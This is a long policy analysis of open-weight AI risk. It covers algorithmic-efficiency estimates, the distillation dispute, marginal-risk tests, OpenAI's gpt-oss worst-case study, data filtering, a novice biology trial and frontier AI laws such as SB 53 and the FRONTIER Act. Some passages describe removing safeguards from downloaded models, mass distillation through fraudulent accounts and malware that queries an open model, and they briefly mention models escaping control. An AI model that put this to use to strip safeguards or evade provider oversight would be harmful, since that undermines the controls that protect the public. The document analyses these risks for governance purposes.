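Small actors would not need published weights if they could train capable models themselves. Training gets cheaper partly because chips improve and partly because researchers find better methods, which raise algorithmic efficiency. A 3x gain in algorithmic efficiency each year means that reaching the same capability takes a third as much computation as it did a year before.

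The best-known estimate, about 3x a year, comes from *Algorithmic Progress in Language Models* (Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues, 2024). They collected over 200 results from 2012 to 2023 on how well language models predicted text, and found that the computation needed for a given accuracy halved about every eight months. Their uncertainty range of 5 to 14 months implies yearly gains of about 1.8x to 5.3x. The estimate covers pre-training and leaves out most of what post-training adds.

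*A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) estimates about 6x. It uses benchmark scores to place models on a common scale, so it captures more of the gains from post-training. Aaron Scher's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025) estimates 16x to 60x, using only models from 2023 to 2025 that reached a given score with less training compute than any earlier model. Scher describes this as a quick analysis that could contain major mistakes.

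These estimates differ mainly because they measure different things. The highest ones describe catching up with an ability that another model has already shown. A follower can learn from published methods, train on a stronger model's outputs and focus on the benchmarks used for comparison, none of which necessarily helps anyone reach a new level of ability first. Comparing individual pairs of models can produce even larger figures. In Epoch AI's data, Kimi K2.5 scored slightly higher than xAI's Grok 4 with an estimated 86 times less training compute, about six months after Grok 4's release. But the compute estimate for Grok 4 is speculative, and picking a pair like this favours the follower.

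A worked example shows what the rates would mean for a hobbyist. Suppose that a training run costs $100 million today and a hobbyist can afford $10,000. The cost has to fall by a factor of 10,000. If efficiency improves by a factor g each year and nothing else changes, the wait in years is:

ln(10,000) ÷ ln(g)

| Yearly gain in efficiency | Years until the run costs $10,000 |
|---|---|
| 3x | 8.4 |
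| 6x | 5.1 |
| 16x | 3.3 |
| 60x | 2.2 |

If chips also gave 30% more computation per dollar each year, the wait would fall to 6.8 years at 3x and 4.5 years at 6x. But the calculation covers only the final run, not failed experiments, data or salaries. The two shortest waits are also the least realistic for a hobbyist working alone, because the rates behind them depend on having a stronger model to learn from.

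*On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach and colleagues, 2025) gives another reason to doubt the shorter waits. It tested important improvements individually and found that much of the measured progress came from changes that help more as the amount of computation grows. The largest was the switch to the transformer, the network design that nearly all current language models use. Progress for small models had been far slower than the usual estimates imply. A hobbyist, who can only afford small runs, would then benefit less than a large company from the same discoveries.

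Even the efficient followers are not small actors. Epoch AI estimates that Moonshot used about 5.8 × 10^24 operations to train Kimi K2.5. The single chip from the first section, working at 40% of its peak, would take about 460 years to do that many. At an assumed rental price of $2 per chip per hour, the computation would cost around $8 million. Volunteers can pool their machines over the internet, but such projects have so far trained much smaller models.

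A hobbyist can download a finished model a few months after the frontier reached that level, for little more than the cost of running it. For now, small actors get near-frontier capability mainly from large developers that publish their weights. If those developers stopped publishing, small actors would still have the models already released, but it would be years before they could train a better one themselves. They would get one sooner only if someone leaked it or another company began publishing.

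### Who gains from better efficiency

Cheaper training does not necessarily narrow the gap between hobbyists and large companies. Pilz, Heim and Brown (2023), in *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities*, explain that it has two effects at once. The access effect is that more people can afford to reach any given level of capability. The performance effect is that everyone, including the companies with the largest budgets, can get more capability from the same budget.

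Suppose a developer spends $100 million on training and a hobbyist spends $10,000. If efficiency triples in a year, each can do what would previously have taken three times the money, so both can train more capable models than they could last year. The developer still has 10,000 times the hobbyist's budget, and that ratio grows if the developer also spends more.

In the example, both learn of a new method at the same time. In practice, a company can keep its best methods secret for a while, which would delay the access effect but let the company benefit from the performance effect immediately. Developers can shorten this delay by describing their methods in technical reports, as DeepSeek did with R1.

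Which effect matters more depends on the harm. When a stronger defence can stop an attack, the gap between the attacker's and defender's models may matter most, and the performance effect could keep the defender ahead. For help with a contagious pathogen, the absolute capability of the attacker's model may matter more. Once a cheap model can guide a novice through the work, it is only partly reassuring that a large company has a better one. Pilz, Heim and Brown conclude that large investors in computing power will tend to encounter new dangers first and should test for them, but that governments should also prepare for dangerous capabilities to become widely available.

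Caputo (2025) suggested in *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier* that if progress stopped depending on ever larger pre-training runs, many more companies would produce frontier models and regulators would struggle to track them. Post-training has since become more important, and several Chinese companies are now months rather than years behind the frontier. But the newcomers are well-funded companies with many chips, so this is a much smaller change than if start-ups and hobbyists were training frontier models.

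### The distillation dispute

How those companies caught up is disputed. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026), published on 23 February, accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax, another Chinese developer, of copying Claude's abilities through distillation. Anthropic said they had used about 24,000 fraudulent accounts for over 16 million exchanges, breaking its terms of service and its ban on use from certain regions. It acknowledged that companies commonly and legitimately distill their own models to make smaller, cheaper versions, but it objected to the three taking Claude's outputs without permission. OpenAI made a similar complaint about DeepSeek to a US House committee that month, according to Just Security.

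The US agencies NSA, CISA and FBI took up the accusation in September. Their *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns Against U.S. AI Companies* (2026) added Alibaba, StepFun and Z.AI to the list and claimed that distillation was the core of these companies' strategy, making development faster and cheaper. Help Net Security's *Chinese AI firms are siphoning capabilities from American models, CISA warns* (2026) reported that the agencies also disputed DeepSeek's often-quoted training cost of $5.6 million, saying it left out the true cost of the distilled data. The agencies said that Moonshot had used a significant amount of data from Claude Fable to train Kimi K3.

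None of the three companies that Anthropic named had responded publicly, or to requests for comment, when TechInformed reported the accusation. Others questioned it. Fortune (2026) raised the problem of where standard industry practice begins. Elon Musk has admitted under cross-examination that xAI used OpenAI's outputs in training (Engadget, *US authorities accuse Chinese AI companies of industrial-scale campaigns*), so the practice is not limited to Chinese companies. Mozilla's report, quoted by Tom's Hardware, called the claim about Kimi K3 "asserted, and unshown".

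Kristy Loke, who researches Chinese AI governance at King's College London, told Tom's Hardware (*AI safety legislation has a conflict-of-interest problem*) that US companies' warnings about Chinese open models reflect both real safety concerns and commercial anxiety. That seems right, but it doesn't make the accusation false. Anthropic can see which accounts sent which requests, and it is unlikely to have invented 16 million of them. But it can't tell from its records how much the Chinese models improved as a result. The exchanges might have been essential to a model, or they might only have saved its developer a few months of work.

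If followers catch up mainly through distillation, closed developers could lengthen the lag by guarding their services better. The agencies recommend stricter identity checks and closer monitoring of accounts, and suggest that developers quietly send suspected distillers to a weaker model. If followers rely mainly on their own engineering, these measures would gain little time. Kimi K3's weak results on cyber tasks fit the first possibility, and The Decoder suggested distillation as an explanation. Distillation can pass on only what the original model outputs, and the public versions of the strongest US models refuse much advanced cyber work. But a shortage of good training data on hacking would produce the same pattern.

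Small actors can distil too, and small-scale distillation is cheap. But the model they improve must already be strong, and unless they can train one, they have to start from weights someone else has published.

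## What publishing a model's weights adds to the risk

If Anthropic decides that a customer is misusing Claude, it can close the account, but Moonshot can't cut off someone who has downloaded Kimi K3.1 Pro. Publishing weights can therefore add to the risk even when the model is less capable than its closed rivals. How much it adds depends on how well the developer's controls would have worked and on what attackers could already do without the model.

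### What a developer gives up

A developer that runs its own model can monitor how people use it, limit or close suspicious accounts, correct a fault for every user at once, and withdraw the model. Toh and Jain (2026) explain in *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* that the developer loses all of these controls over a downloaded copy. The developer can still publish a corrected version, but Tse and colleagues note that this helps only if users choose to install it. The developer can also ask Hugging Face to take the files down, but people can pass on existing copies. People who have the weights can also remove built-in safeguards, such as the model's training to refuse dangerous requests.

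Tests before release also become less informative. The developer tests one version of the model, and other people then make altered versions that nobody has to test. A good result for the original is weak evidence that the altered versions are safe.

Companies that host an open model can still provide some oversight of its use. Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues (2024), in *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models*, point out that a company offering an open model as a service knows which model its customers are using, so it could work with the developer to monitor them. But this monitoring wouldn't cover people who run the model on their own hardware.

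Open models should be compared with closed models as they exist, with imperfect controls. If Anthropic's account of the distillation campaigns is right, a determined customer can get a lot out of a closed model before anyone intervenes. A developer that publishes a model's weights gives up these controls, which still have some value because they let the developer respond when it learns something new.

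Publishing a model's weights can't be undone, which matters most when nobody is sure how dangerous the model is. A developer can keep a model closed for six more months and publish it if the tests are reassuring, but it can't reverse a release if the tests turn out badly. Users go without the model in the meantime, and waiting gains little if an equally capable model is already available to download. The case for waiting therefore depends on what the release would add to what people already have.

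### The marginal-risk test

The marginal risk of releasing a model's weights is the risk the release adds beyond what existing models, the internet and other tools already allow. A model that repeats facts from Wikipedia about a dangerous virus adds very little risk, however alarming its answers look. Kapoor and colleagues proposed a six-step test for assessing marginal risk and applied it to the use of AI to find software flaws automatically.

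| Step | What it asks | Their answer for finding software flaws, early 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Threat | Who would do what, and with what resources? | Individual hackers, small groups or states look for flaws to exploit |
| Existing risk | How much of this can happen without open models? | A lot: attackers have long had automated tools for finding flaws |
| Existing defences | What already limits the harm? | Several layers of security, defenders' own searches for flaws, and rewards for people who report them |
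| Added risk | What do open models add? | They knew of no evidence that attackers had succeeded with one |
| Ease of defence | Can defenders adapt? | Yes: they can use the same models and have better access to their own systems |
| Uncertainty | What does the answer assume? | Defenders keep having better tools and invest in using them, and better models don't tip the balance towards attackers |

Kapoor and colleagues concluded that the marginal risk was low. When they applied the same test to fake sexual images of real people, they judged the marginal risk considerable. Open models had made these images much easier for non-experts to produce, victims had already suffered, and the models could run on a phone or laptop. The researchers also thought that good defences would be hard to find.

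Academics led the work, with co-authors from Hugging Face, Meta and Mozilla, all of which have promoted open models. The second result suggests that the test isn't just a way to approve every release. The paper also applies the test to seven earlier studies of misuse and finds that six skipped or only partly completed some of the steps. Those six studies aren't necessarily wrong, but they didn't show that open models increased the risk.

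The answer for software flaws is nearly three years old, and GLM-5.3's cheap attacks on newly repaired Firefox flaws, described in the previous section, are a slightly different threat. Skilled attackers could already make such attacks by hand, so the existing risk is substantial. The main defence is quick updating. The open model makes the attacks faster and lowers the skill required. Defenders can respond by updating faster, but this is easier for a browser than for hospital equipment.

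It no longer seems safe to call the added risk from this threat low, at least for organisations that are slow to update. Epoch AI showed that the model can produce such attacks, but not that criminals are using it to do so. The comparison with closed models is also less clear than it looks. Kapoor and colleagues point out that the developer of a closed model may struggle to tell an attacker from a security researcher, because both make the same requests.

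The test's result can change with how the attacker is described. Zhang proposes specifying the attacker's technical skill, knowledge of the subject, organisation, infrastructure, money and time before any evaluation begins. A release that greatly helps a competent student might add nothing for a state laboratory. The result also depends on what the model is compared with. A model that looks risky next to a search engine can look harmless next to the best closed model, and Zhang notes that evaluators often struggle to agree on a comparison.

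Even a complete assessment doesn't settle whether to publish the weights. Kapoor and colleagues acknowledge that their test can't weigh the added risk against the benefits or cover dangers nobody has thought of. They also left out scenarios in which AI systems take control from people.

### When small increases add up

The main objection to the test is that many releases can each add very little risk but together add a lot. Suppose each new open model increases some risk by 3% over the one before, and every publisher compares its model only with the latest rival. Each can truthfully say its release changes almost nothing, but after 24 releases the risk has doubled, since 1.03^24 is about 2.03.

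Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025), in *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, OpenAI's study of its own open model, warn that successive releases could raise risk to a dangerous level even if no single release raises it much. They recommend considering absolute risk as well as marginal risk. Tse and colleagues, writing for the Chinese open-weight developer Z.AI and the social enterprise Concordia AI, suggest that developers periodically review the cumulative trend in risk.

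One reply is that the test doesn't require a moving baseline. Kapoor and colleagues allow comparisons with situations other than the present one, including hypothetical ones. A regulator could fix the baseline at a particular date and limit the total increase. With a 20% limit in the example above, the first six releases would pass and the seventh would fail.

The marginal test, which compares each release with those already available, can justify every release in a series. Blocking the seventh release achieves little if the sixth is still available and almost as dangerous, but a publisher could make the same argument for the eighth and every release after it. The test is useful for judging what one decision changes, but deciding where the series should stop requires a limit on total risk. That limit is harder to set because someone has to decide how much risk is too much.

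### OpenAI's worst-case study of gpt-oss

OpenAI tried to measure both kinds of risk before it published gpt-oss in August 2025. Earlier publishers had mostly reported how often a model refused dangerous requests, which is weak evidence of what it could do after someone altered it. Wallace and colleagues at OpenAI instead trained the larger model, gpt-oss-120b, to be as capable as possible in biology and cybersecurity, then tested it.

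They assumed a skilled attacker who had good training software, could collect specialist data and could spend at least $1 million on computing, but could not build such a model from scratch. Few attackers have all of that, so the test is demanding. They then compared the altered model with OpenAI's closed o3 and with the open models DeepSeek R1-0528, Kimi K2 and Qwen3 Thinking.

In biology, the altered gpt-oss beat o3 by one point on a test of practical laboratory knowledge and did worse than o3 on the other three internal tests. It fell short of human experts at finding mistakes in laboratory procedures. It generally outscored the other open models, though often only slightly. In separate tests with SecureBio, a biosecurity non-profit, it scored about the same as o3 on average and roughly three to five points above DeepSeek R1-0528 with web browsing.

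In cybersecurity, the extra training made little difference. Wallace and colleagues trained the model on 264 hacking puzzles and tested it on a separate set of professional-level puzzles, where any improvement was within the margin of error. No version did better than o3. In the simulated networks, every model failed every task unless it received hints.

OpenAI concluded that gpt-oss might add a small amount of biological capability to what people could already download, and it published the model. It probably overestimated that amount, because it gave gpt-oss extra training before comparing it with other open models, which might also have improved with the same training.

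The study may have missed some of the danger. The attacker in the study used fairly simple tools, and the training data included no previously unknown flaws in real software. Most of the tests measured harmless skills that an attacker would need, because nobody can ethically test the attack itself. OpenAI was also judging its own product. It published its methods in outline and involved outside evaluators, but it chose the comparisons and made the decision.

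For the biology comparison, OpenAI used a non-public version of o3 that didn't refuse dangerous requests, to approximate what a clever attacker might get from the public version. An open model that only matches this version could still add risk, because an attacker using the public o3 would have had to get past its safeguards without losing the account.

The study is now most useful for its method. Its finding that open models were well below a dangerous level in cybersecurity can't be assumed to hold in late 2026, because they have since advanced so far on hacking tasks. In July 2025, OpenAI began treating ChatGPT Agent, a closed product, as "High" in biological capability. Its standard for High is that a model gives novices meaningful help with making a known biological threat. The lag between closed and open models in biology hasn't been measured, but if it resembled the general lag, open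 models would have reached a similar level by early 2026.

### Filtering the training data

If people can remove safeguards from a downloaded model, a publisher might do better to keep dangerous knowledge out of the model during training. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) tested this by training several models from scratch, each with 6.9 billion weights. Some learned from ordinary data and others from data filtered to remove documents that seemed related to biological threats.

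Their filter worked in two stages. A simple program searched for suspicious terms and cleared more than 90% of documents. A small language model then checked the rest and selected which to remove. The two stages together added less than 1% to the computation for training. In the strictest version, the researchers skipped the second stage and removed every document the first had flagged, about 8–9% of the total.

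The filtered models did much worse on questions about biological threats, with no measurable loss on unrelated subjects. The filtering remained effective even after the researchers tried to teach the models the missing material through 10,000 steps of further training on about 300 million tokens (pieces of text) of relevant biology. Safeguards that developers add after the main training usually fail within a few hundred steps of such training.

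This is encouraging, but 300 million tokens is small compared with the 550 billion in the original training, and O'Brien and colleagues say that someone able to do any further training could probably do more. They think good data might be harder to obtain than the capacity for more training. The filtered models could also answer well when given the relevant text, so a model connected to a search engine might find what it hadn't learned. No combination of defences in the study withstood every combination of attacks.

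OpenAI's experience looks less promising. It had filtered harmful material from gpt-oss's training data and roughly halved several biology datasets, yet the model did about as well in biology as o4-mini, a closed model whose biology data had not been reduced in this way. This is compatible with the result from O'Brien and colleagues, who tried to remove nearly everything relevant. Halving a dataset leaves plenty to learn from, especially when the same facts appear in many documents. OpenAI also compared two models that may have differed in other ways, so it couldn't isolate the effect of the filtering.

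It isn't clear how well strict filtering would work on a frontier model. The experimental models were small, even by the standards of open models, and weaker than others of their size. The tests used multiple-choice questions and similar exercises about harmless stand-ins for dangerous knowledge. A much larger model might infer the missing facts from the other biology it learned. Filtering is probably less suited to cybersecurity, because attacking software takes many of the same skills as writing it.

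### A laboratory trial with novices

High scores on biology tests would matter less if beginners couldn't use the answers. The best evidence on whether they can comes from a randomised trial reported in February 2026, *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*. Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) recruited 153 people with little laboratory experience and gave them 39 four-hour sessions in a real laboratory over eight weeks. They randomly assigned 77 people to a group that could use language models as well as the internet, and 76 to a group that could use only the internet.

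The participants used harmless materials to attempt five tasks that together resemble making a virus from a known genetic sequence. They had objectives but no instructions, and no one to teach them the techniques. The main measure was how many people completed the three central tasks. Four people (5.2%) did so in the group with language models, and five (6.6%) did so in the internet group.

The models may still have helped. So few people finished in either group that the result is consistent with the models making success a quarter as likely or 2.6 times as likely. The researchers had planned for success rates of about 19% and 40%. With the rates they saw, the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling in the odds of success.

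Other results suggest a modest benefit. In the group with language models, 68.8% succeeded at growing cells, compared with 55.3% of the other group, although the difference narrowly missed statistical significance. The group with models also got further through the intermediate steps of most tasks. Hong and colleagues combined the results in an analysis they hadn't originally planned, and estimated that the models made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.62.

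Part of the problem was that the models often gave wrong genetic sequences and reagents, and a novice couldn't easily spot the errors. Both groups named YouTube as their most helpful resource. A video of someone handling cells may be better than even an expert's written explanation.

The participants used closed models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, without the filters that normally block dangerous biology questions. This makes the trial more relevant to open models, because a downloaded model has no such filters unless its user adds them. But the models dated from mid-2025. OpenAI's GPT-5 arrived about two weeks before the trial ended, and by April 2026 the open model Kimi K2.6 scored slightly higher than GPT-5 on Epoch AI's general index. The trial is therefore reasonable evidence about what a novice could have done with an open model in early 2026, but weaker evidence about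 the better open models available now.

Real attackers would face obstacles that the trial left out, including getting the materials and setting up a laboratory. They might also have more time, more skill or better tools than the participants. Hong and colleagues say their result may not be a suitable worst-case estimate. The result is a good reason to distrust claims, based only on high test scores, that a novice could make a biological weapon with a model's help, but it doesn't rule out that a newer model would help much more.

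### Recorded misuse

Experiments show what people could do with open models, but not how often they do it. The most clearly documented harm is still the abusive imagery that Kapoor and colleagues described in early 2024. Some public cases from 2025 involving text models show how much the details matter.

In July 2025, Ukraine's government computer emergency team, CERT-UA, reported malware called LameHug in emails to government officials. The malware sent instructions to an open Qwen model and ran the commands it returned. CERT-UA linked it, with moderate confidence, to APT28, a hacking group associated with Russian military intelligence. The commands were simple enough for the attackers to have written themselves, so the model probably added little. The malware also accessed the model through Hugging Face's online service, so the host could in principle have intervened.

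A month later, the security company ESET announced that it had found ransomware, software that locks a victim's files so an attacker can demand payment, built on the smaller version of gpt-oss. The program turned out to be a prototype by researchers at New York University. It showed that such a tool was possible, but it wasn't evidence that criminals were using one.

The 2026 break-ins described earlier were accidents involving closed models, so they aren't evidence of how much publishing weights adds to the risk. Misuse of private copies often goes unrecorded, so a short list of known cases doesn't show that it is rare. People have modified thousands of open models to disable their safeguards, which shows that there is demand for such models. Some of that demand comes from researchers and people annoyed by needless refusals, so the number of modified models doesn't indicate how many people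 use them for crime.

### Who can use the largest models

Tse and colleagues argue that, for the largest open models, the risk of misuse comes mainly from well-resourced attackers, because running and modifying these models takes a lot of computing power and expertise. They give no cost figures. Z.AI publishes some of the largest open models, so it has an interest in this conclusion, but the reasoning is plausible given the hardware these models need.

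However, while each user has to pay to run a model, only one person has to pay to modify it. Tse and colleagues themselves note that a capable team can alter a model and release the new version for ordinary users. The attacker OpenAI imagines might spend $1 million or more on extra training, and everyone who downloaded the result would benefit from that training for free.

The remaining barrier is the cost of running the model. At the rental price assumed in the previous section, a full week on eight data-centre chips costs $6,720. This would deter a casual user but not a criminal group that expects to earn more from one attack. A person with a few thousand dollars and some technical skill can run the model, so the cost does not limit misuse to well-resourced attackers.

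The risk a release adds also depends on who benefits from it. A state with its own AI companies may gain little from one more downloadable model, while a small criminal group that can afford to rent chips but could never train a model might gain much more. Many groups other than states seem able to afford to run such a model. If only states could, the added risk could be fairly low.

The barrier also weakens as smaller models improve. If models that fit on a consumer graphics card are still about a year behind the frontier, an ability would reach home computers roughly five to eight months after it first appeared in a large open model. This estimate is close to a guess because the one-year figure is old.

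The delay before small models catch up with larger ones may also vary by subject. Small models have less room to store facts, so they could take longer to gain detailed biological knowledge than general reasoning or coding ability. But a small model can look facts up, and an attacker who doesn't need a quick answer can let it run for days. Wallace and colleagues thought it possible that even small open models would eventually reach OpenAI's High level if progress continued. The cost of running a model would then do very little to limit who could misuse it.

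## Rules that apply only to large developers

Under the narrowest of the four positions, the law would regulate only the companies that train the most capable models, not the people who download them. Such a law needs a test to determine which companies must comply. Companies must be able to apply the test early, ideally before training ends, and without knowing how dangerous the model will turn out to be. Lawmakers have therefore relied on figures from a company's own records, such as the computing power it used, its revenue or its spending.

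A compute threshold imposes duties on any developer that trains a model above it, including a small company, whereas an entity-based threshold depends on the company's size and can cover a developer that trains only small models. Most recent American proposals combine the two. They cover developers that train a model with more than 10^26 operations, and the extent of each developer's duties depends on its revenue or spending.

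### SB 1047 and Newsom's veto

SB 1047, a 2024 California bill by state senator Scott Wiener, initially set its scope by the model alone, covering those trained with more than 10^26 operations. Critics objected that computing gets cheaper every year, so a threshold set at the frontier would soon cover ordinary models. Ball and Ramakrishnan recount that a later amendment added a second condition, that the computing for the training run had to cost at least $100 million.

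The cost condition could soon have excluded training runs of 10^26 operations. At $2 per chip per hour, such a run costs about $139 million on the chip from the first section. If a dollar bought 30% more computation each year, the same run would fall below the law's $100 million threshold after about 15 months.

The bill would have required developers of covered models to submit safety plans and take reasonable care to avoid "critical harms", such as mass casualties or more than $500 million in damage. The state's attorney general could have sued developers whose failure to do so caused such a harm. The legislature passed the bill, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it in September 2024.

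In his veto message, Newsom argued that the bill could give the public a false sense of security because it focused on the largest and most expensive models, while smaller, specialised ones might prove as dangerous or more dangerous. He also objected that the bill did not account for whether anyone was using a system in a high-risk setting.

Newsom was right that size is a poor guide to capability. That same month, OpenAI released o1-mini, a small reasoning model that Ball and Ramakrishnan say could outperform many frontier models in coding and mathematics. But his argument is a strange reason to reject a bill that many critics thought too broad. If small models can be as dangerous as large ones, the obvious remedy is to cover more developers, including start-ups and universities. A year later he signed a law that kept the 10^26 threshold and put its heaviest duties on fewer companies. The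 new law mostly required disclosure, which may explain his decision to sign better than model size does.

### The state laws that followed

California's SB 53 has applied since January 2026. It calls a company a frontier developer if it has trained, or started to train, a general-purpose model using more than 10^26 operations. The company is a large frontier developer if it and its affiliates also had combined revenue above $500 million in the previous calendar year.

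Every frontier developer must publish a report when it releases a new frontier model and tell the state about critical safety incidents, normally within 15 days. Large frontier developers must also publish a safety framework, follow it, and send the state regular summaries of the risks from models they use internally. Only large developers face the law's civil penalties of up to $1 million per violation.

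New York's RAISE Act, in its final form, uses the same two figures and takes effect on 1 January 2027. It requires incidents to be reported within 72 hours. The Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* notes that Illinois lawmakers also passed a frontier safety bill in 2026. The Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) of the main federal bill lists Illinois' SB 315 alongside the California and New York laws as closely related, but doesn't give SB 315's thresholds.

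Utah came close to joining them with HB 286, which also set its threshold at 10^26 operations and put its heaviest duties on developers earning at least $500 million a year. Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026) reports that the bill cleared a House committee without dissent, then died in the state Senate after the White House announced its opposition.

### The FRONTIER Act's three tiers

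The main federal proposal is the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (H.R. 9925, 2026). It starts at the same 10^26 threshold but adds two higher tiers, and companies in each tier also have the duties of the tiers below.

| Tier | Who is in it | Main duties |
|---|---|---|
| Frontier developer | Has trained, or begun to train, a model with more than 10^26 operations | Publish a report with each new or substantially modified frontier model; report critical safety incidents within 72 hours |
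| Large frontier developer | Also has revenue above $50 million and AI development spending of at least $1 billion | Publish and follow a safety framework; hire an independent auditor every year; register with the Commerce Department; summarise the risks of internal use, normally every three months |
| Very large frontier developer | Also has revenue above $5 billion and AI development spending of at least $10 billion | Keep a licensed outside organisation to assess its safeguards, with a report at least every six months |

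The dollar thresholds cover a company and its affiliates over the previous 36 months, so they are lower than they look beside California's annual figure. A company with revenue of $20 million a year would meet the revenue threshold for the large tier, but to qualify for that tier it would also need to spend about $333 million a year on AI.

An auditor of a large developer checks whether the company followed its own framework, while the licensed organisation that examines a very large developer also checks whether the framework and other safeguards are good enough. The bill's standard is that a model's expected benefits must outweigh its catastrophic risk. The bill defines that risk as a foreseeable and material chance of contributing to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. The incident must involve certain kinds of weapon, a model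 acting with little human oversight, or a model escaping control.

If the Secretary of Commerce finds that a model presents an imminent catastrophic risk, the Secretary can suspend its development, release or internal use, even if the developer is in the lowest tier. A provisional order lasts up to 45 days and a final one up to 90, though the Secretary can renew a final order on a new finding. Violations can bring penalties of up to $10 million a day, and wilful violations are crimes.

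The reporting duty would have applied to some of the events of 2026 if the models involved were above the compute threshold. The bill counts "loss of control" as a critical safety incident but doesn't define the phrase. OpenAI discovered the Medicare breach in August and told the Australian government on 10 September. If the breach counted as loss of control, the company would have had to report it to the US Commerce Department within three days of having good reason to believe it had happened. The bill wouldn't have required OpenAI to tell Australia.

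### Where the federal proposals stand

LegiScan's *FRONTIER Act* (2026) records that the bill's sponsors introduced it on 23 July 2026 and that the House referred it to two committees the same day. The sponsor's announcement, Office of Rep. Jay Obernolte's *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI* (2026), has the same date. But Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026) gives June, probably because the same two lawmakers released a discussion draft of a broader bill, the Great American AI Act, that month. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *FRONTIER Act Improves on Prior Proposal, but Requires Critical Changes* says the sponsors introduced the bill on a Tuesday, but 23 July was a Thursday. The group may have been counting from an earlier announcement. This report uses 23 July because the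 legislative record is the best evidence.

The bill's future is unclear. Much of the dispute concerns preemption, in which a federal law displaces state laws on the same subject. The June draft would have blocked many state AI rules for three years. According to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026), critics said this would turn the minimum that states had set into a maximum. The narrower July bill would stop states from imposing new duties on AI developers in transparency about catastrophic risks, outside audits and incident reporting, the main subjects of SB 53 and the RAISE Act.

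On 19 November the Democratic co-author, Lori Trahan, published an outline that reversed much of this. Her version would override weaker state laws but leave more protective ones in place, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026). It would also widen incident reporting and require disclosures and audits for recursive self-improvement, where AI systems help build their successors with little human involvement, according to *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026). As of 1 December, Trahan had not released the full text, and her Republican co-author, Jay Obernolte, had not agreed to the changes.

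Trahan's bill will lapse if it doesn't pass before the current Congress ends in early January, and she would then have to introduce it again. Democrats will control both chambers of the next Congress, but President Trump could still veto the bill. AP reported on 4 December that lawmakers had not agreed whether federal rules should override state ones.

Anthropic has written a competing bill, which has not yet been introduced. The company shared the draft privately with members of Congress, according to Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026). The draft follows a framework that Anthropic published in June. That framework would cover developers of very large models that have more than $500 million in yearly AI revenue or spend more than $1 billion a year on AI research.

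Covered developers would have to test their models for serious risks, publish safety plans and reports on new models, protect whistleblowers and report major incidents. Registered outside evaluators would review them regularly. To stop a model, the government would have to ask a federal judge in Washington for an order, and it could do so only if the model posed a near-term risk of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage. Under the FRONTIER Act, the Commerce Secretary could act first and defend the decision afterwards, which is faster but gives one official more power.

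A third proposal, the AI Kill Switch Act, sets both of its thresholds in dollars. The computing used to train the system must cost more than $100 million at US cloud prices. An operator that offers the system to others must also have earned at least $500 million from it in the previous year. Using US prices is sensible because it stops foreign developers with cheap or subsidised chips from falling below the training threshold. But Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026) reports that the bill covers only systems offered to third parties and excludes incidents during structured testing. Its sponsors introduced it two days after OpenAI disclosed its part in the Hugging Face break-in, but the bill probably wouldn't have covered that incident, because it started during a test of an unreleased model.

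### Four invented developers

These thresholds are easier to compare on examples. Suppose that four developers have the following figures:

- An established company has revenue of $5 billion a year, most of it from AI, and spends $4 billion a year on AI. Its largest model took slightly more than 10^26 operations.
- A start-up has a model of the same size, revenue of $50 million a year and AI spending of $200 million a year.
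- A foreign publisher has revenue of $100 million a year and spends $250 million on AI. It trained a near-frontier model with 3 × 10^25 operations and released the weights.
- A hobbyist fine-tunes a downloaded model with 27 billion weights on a gaming card.

The first two models are slightly above 10^26 operations because SB 53 and the FRONTIER Act apply only to models trained with more than that. The table is also based on the assumptions that each developer's figures have been stable for three years and that Anthropic's term "very large" includes models of this size.

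| Developer | SB 53 | FRONTIER Act | Anthropic's framework | Ball and Ramakrishnan's $1 billion example |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Established company | All duties | All duties, including the licensed outside organisation | Covered | Covered |
| Start-up | Basic duties only | Basic duties only | Not covered | Not covered |
| Foreign publisher | Not covered | Not covered | Not covered | Not covered |
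| Hobbyist | Not covered | Not covered | Not covered | Not covered |

The established company falls in the FRONTIER Act's highest tier because its three-year totals are $15 billion in revenue and $12 billion in AI spending. The start-up's spending totals $600 million, $400 million short of the large tier. If investors gave it enough to spend $350 million a year, it would pass $1 billion in three years and have to publish a framework, register and hire an auditor.

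Whether the FRONTIER Act covers a hobbyist who fine-tunes an open-weight model depends slightly on how a court reads it. The Act's compute total includes later fine-tuning as well as the original training run. But it defines a frontier developer as someone who trained a frontier model using the required amount of compute, and the hobbyist didn't do that. This reasoning doesn't apply to rules that explicitly cover people who modify models.

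The foreign publisher is the most important case. It has released a near-frontier model that nobody can withdraw, and none of the four tests covers it. Even if the model had been trained with more than 10^26 operations, the company would have only the basic duties under SB 53 and the FRONTIER Act. The federal bill does count publishing weights as a form of release, and it covers companies operating in "foreign commerce", but collecting a penalty from a company with no American office or bank account would be much harder.

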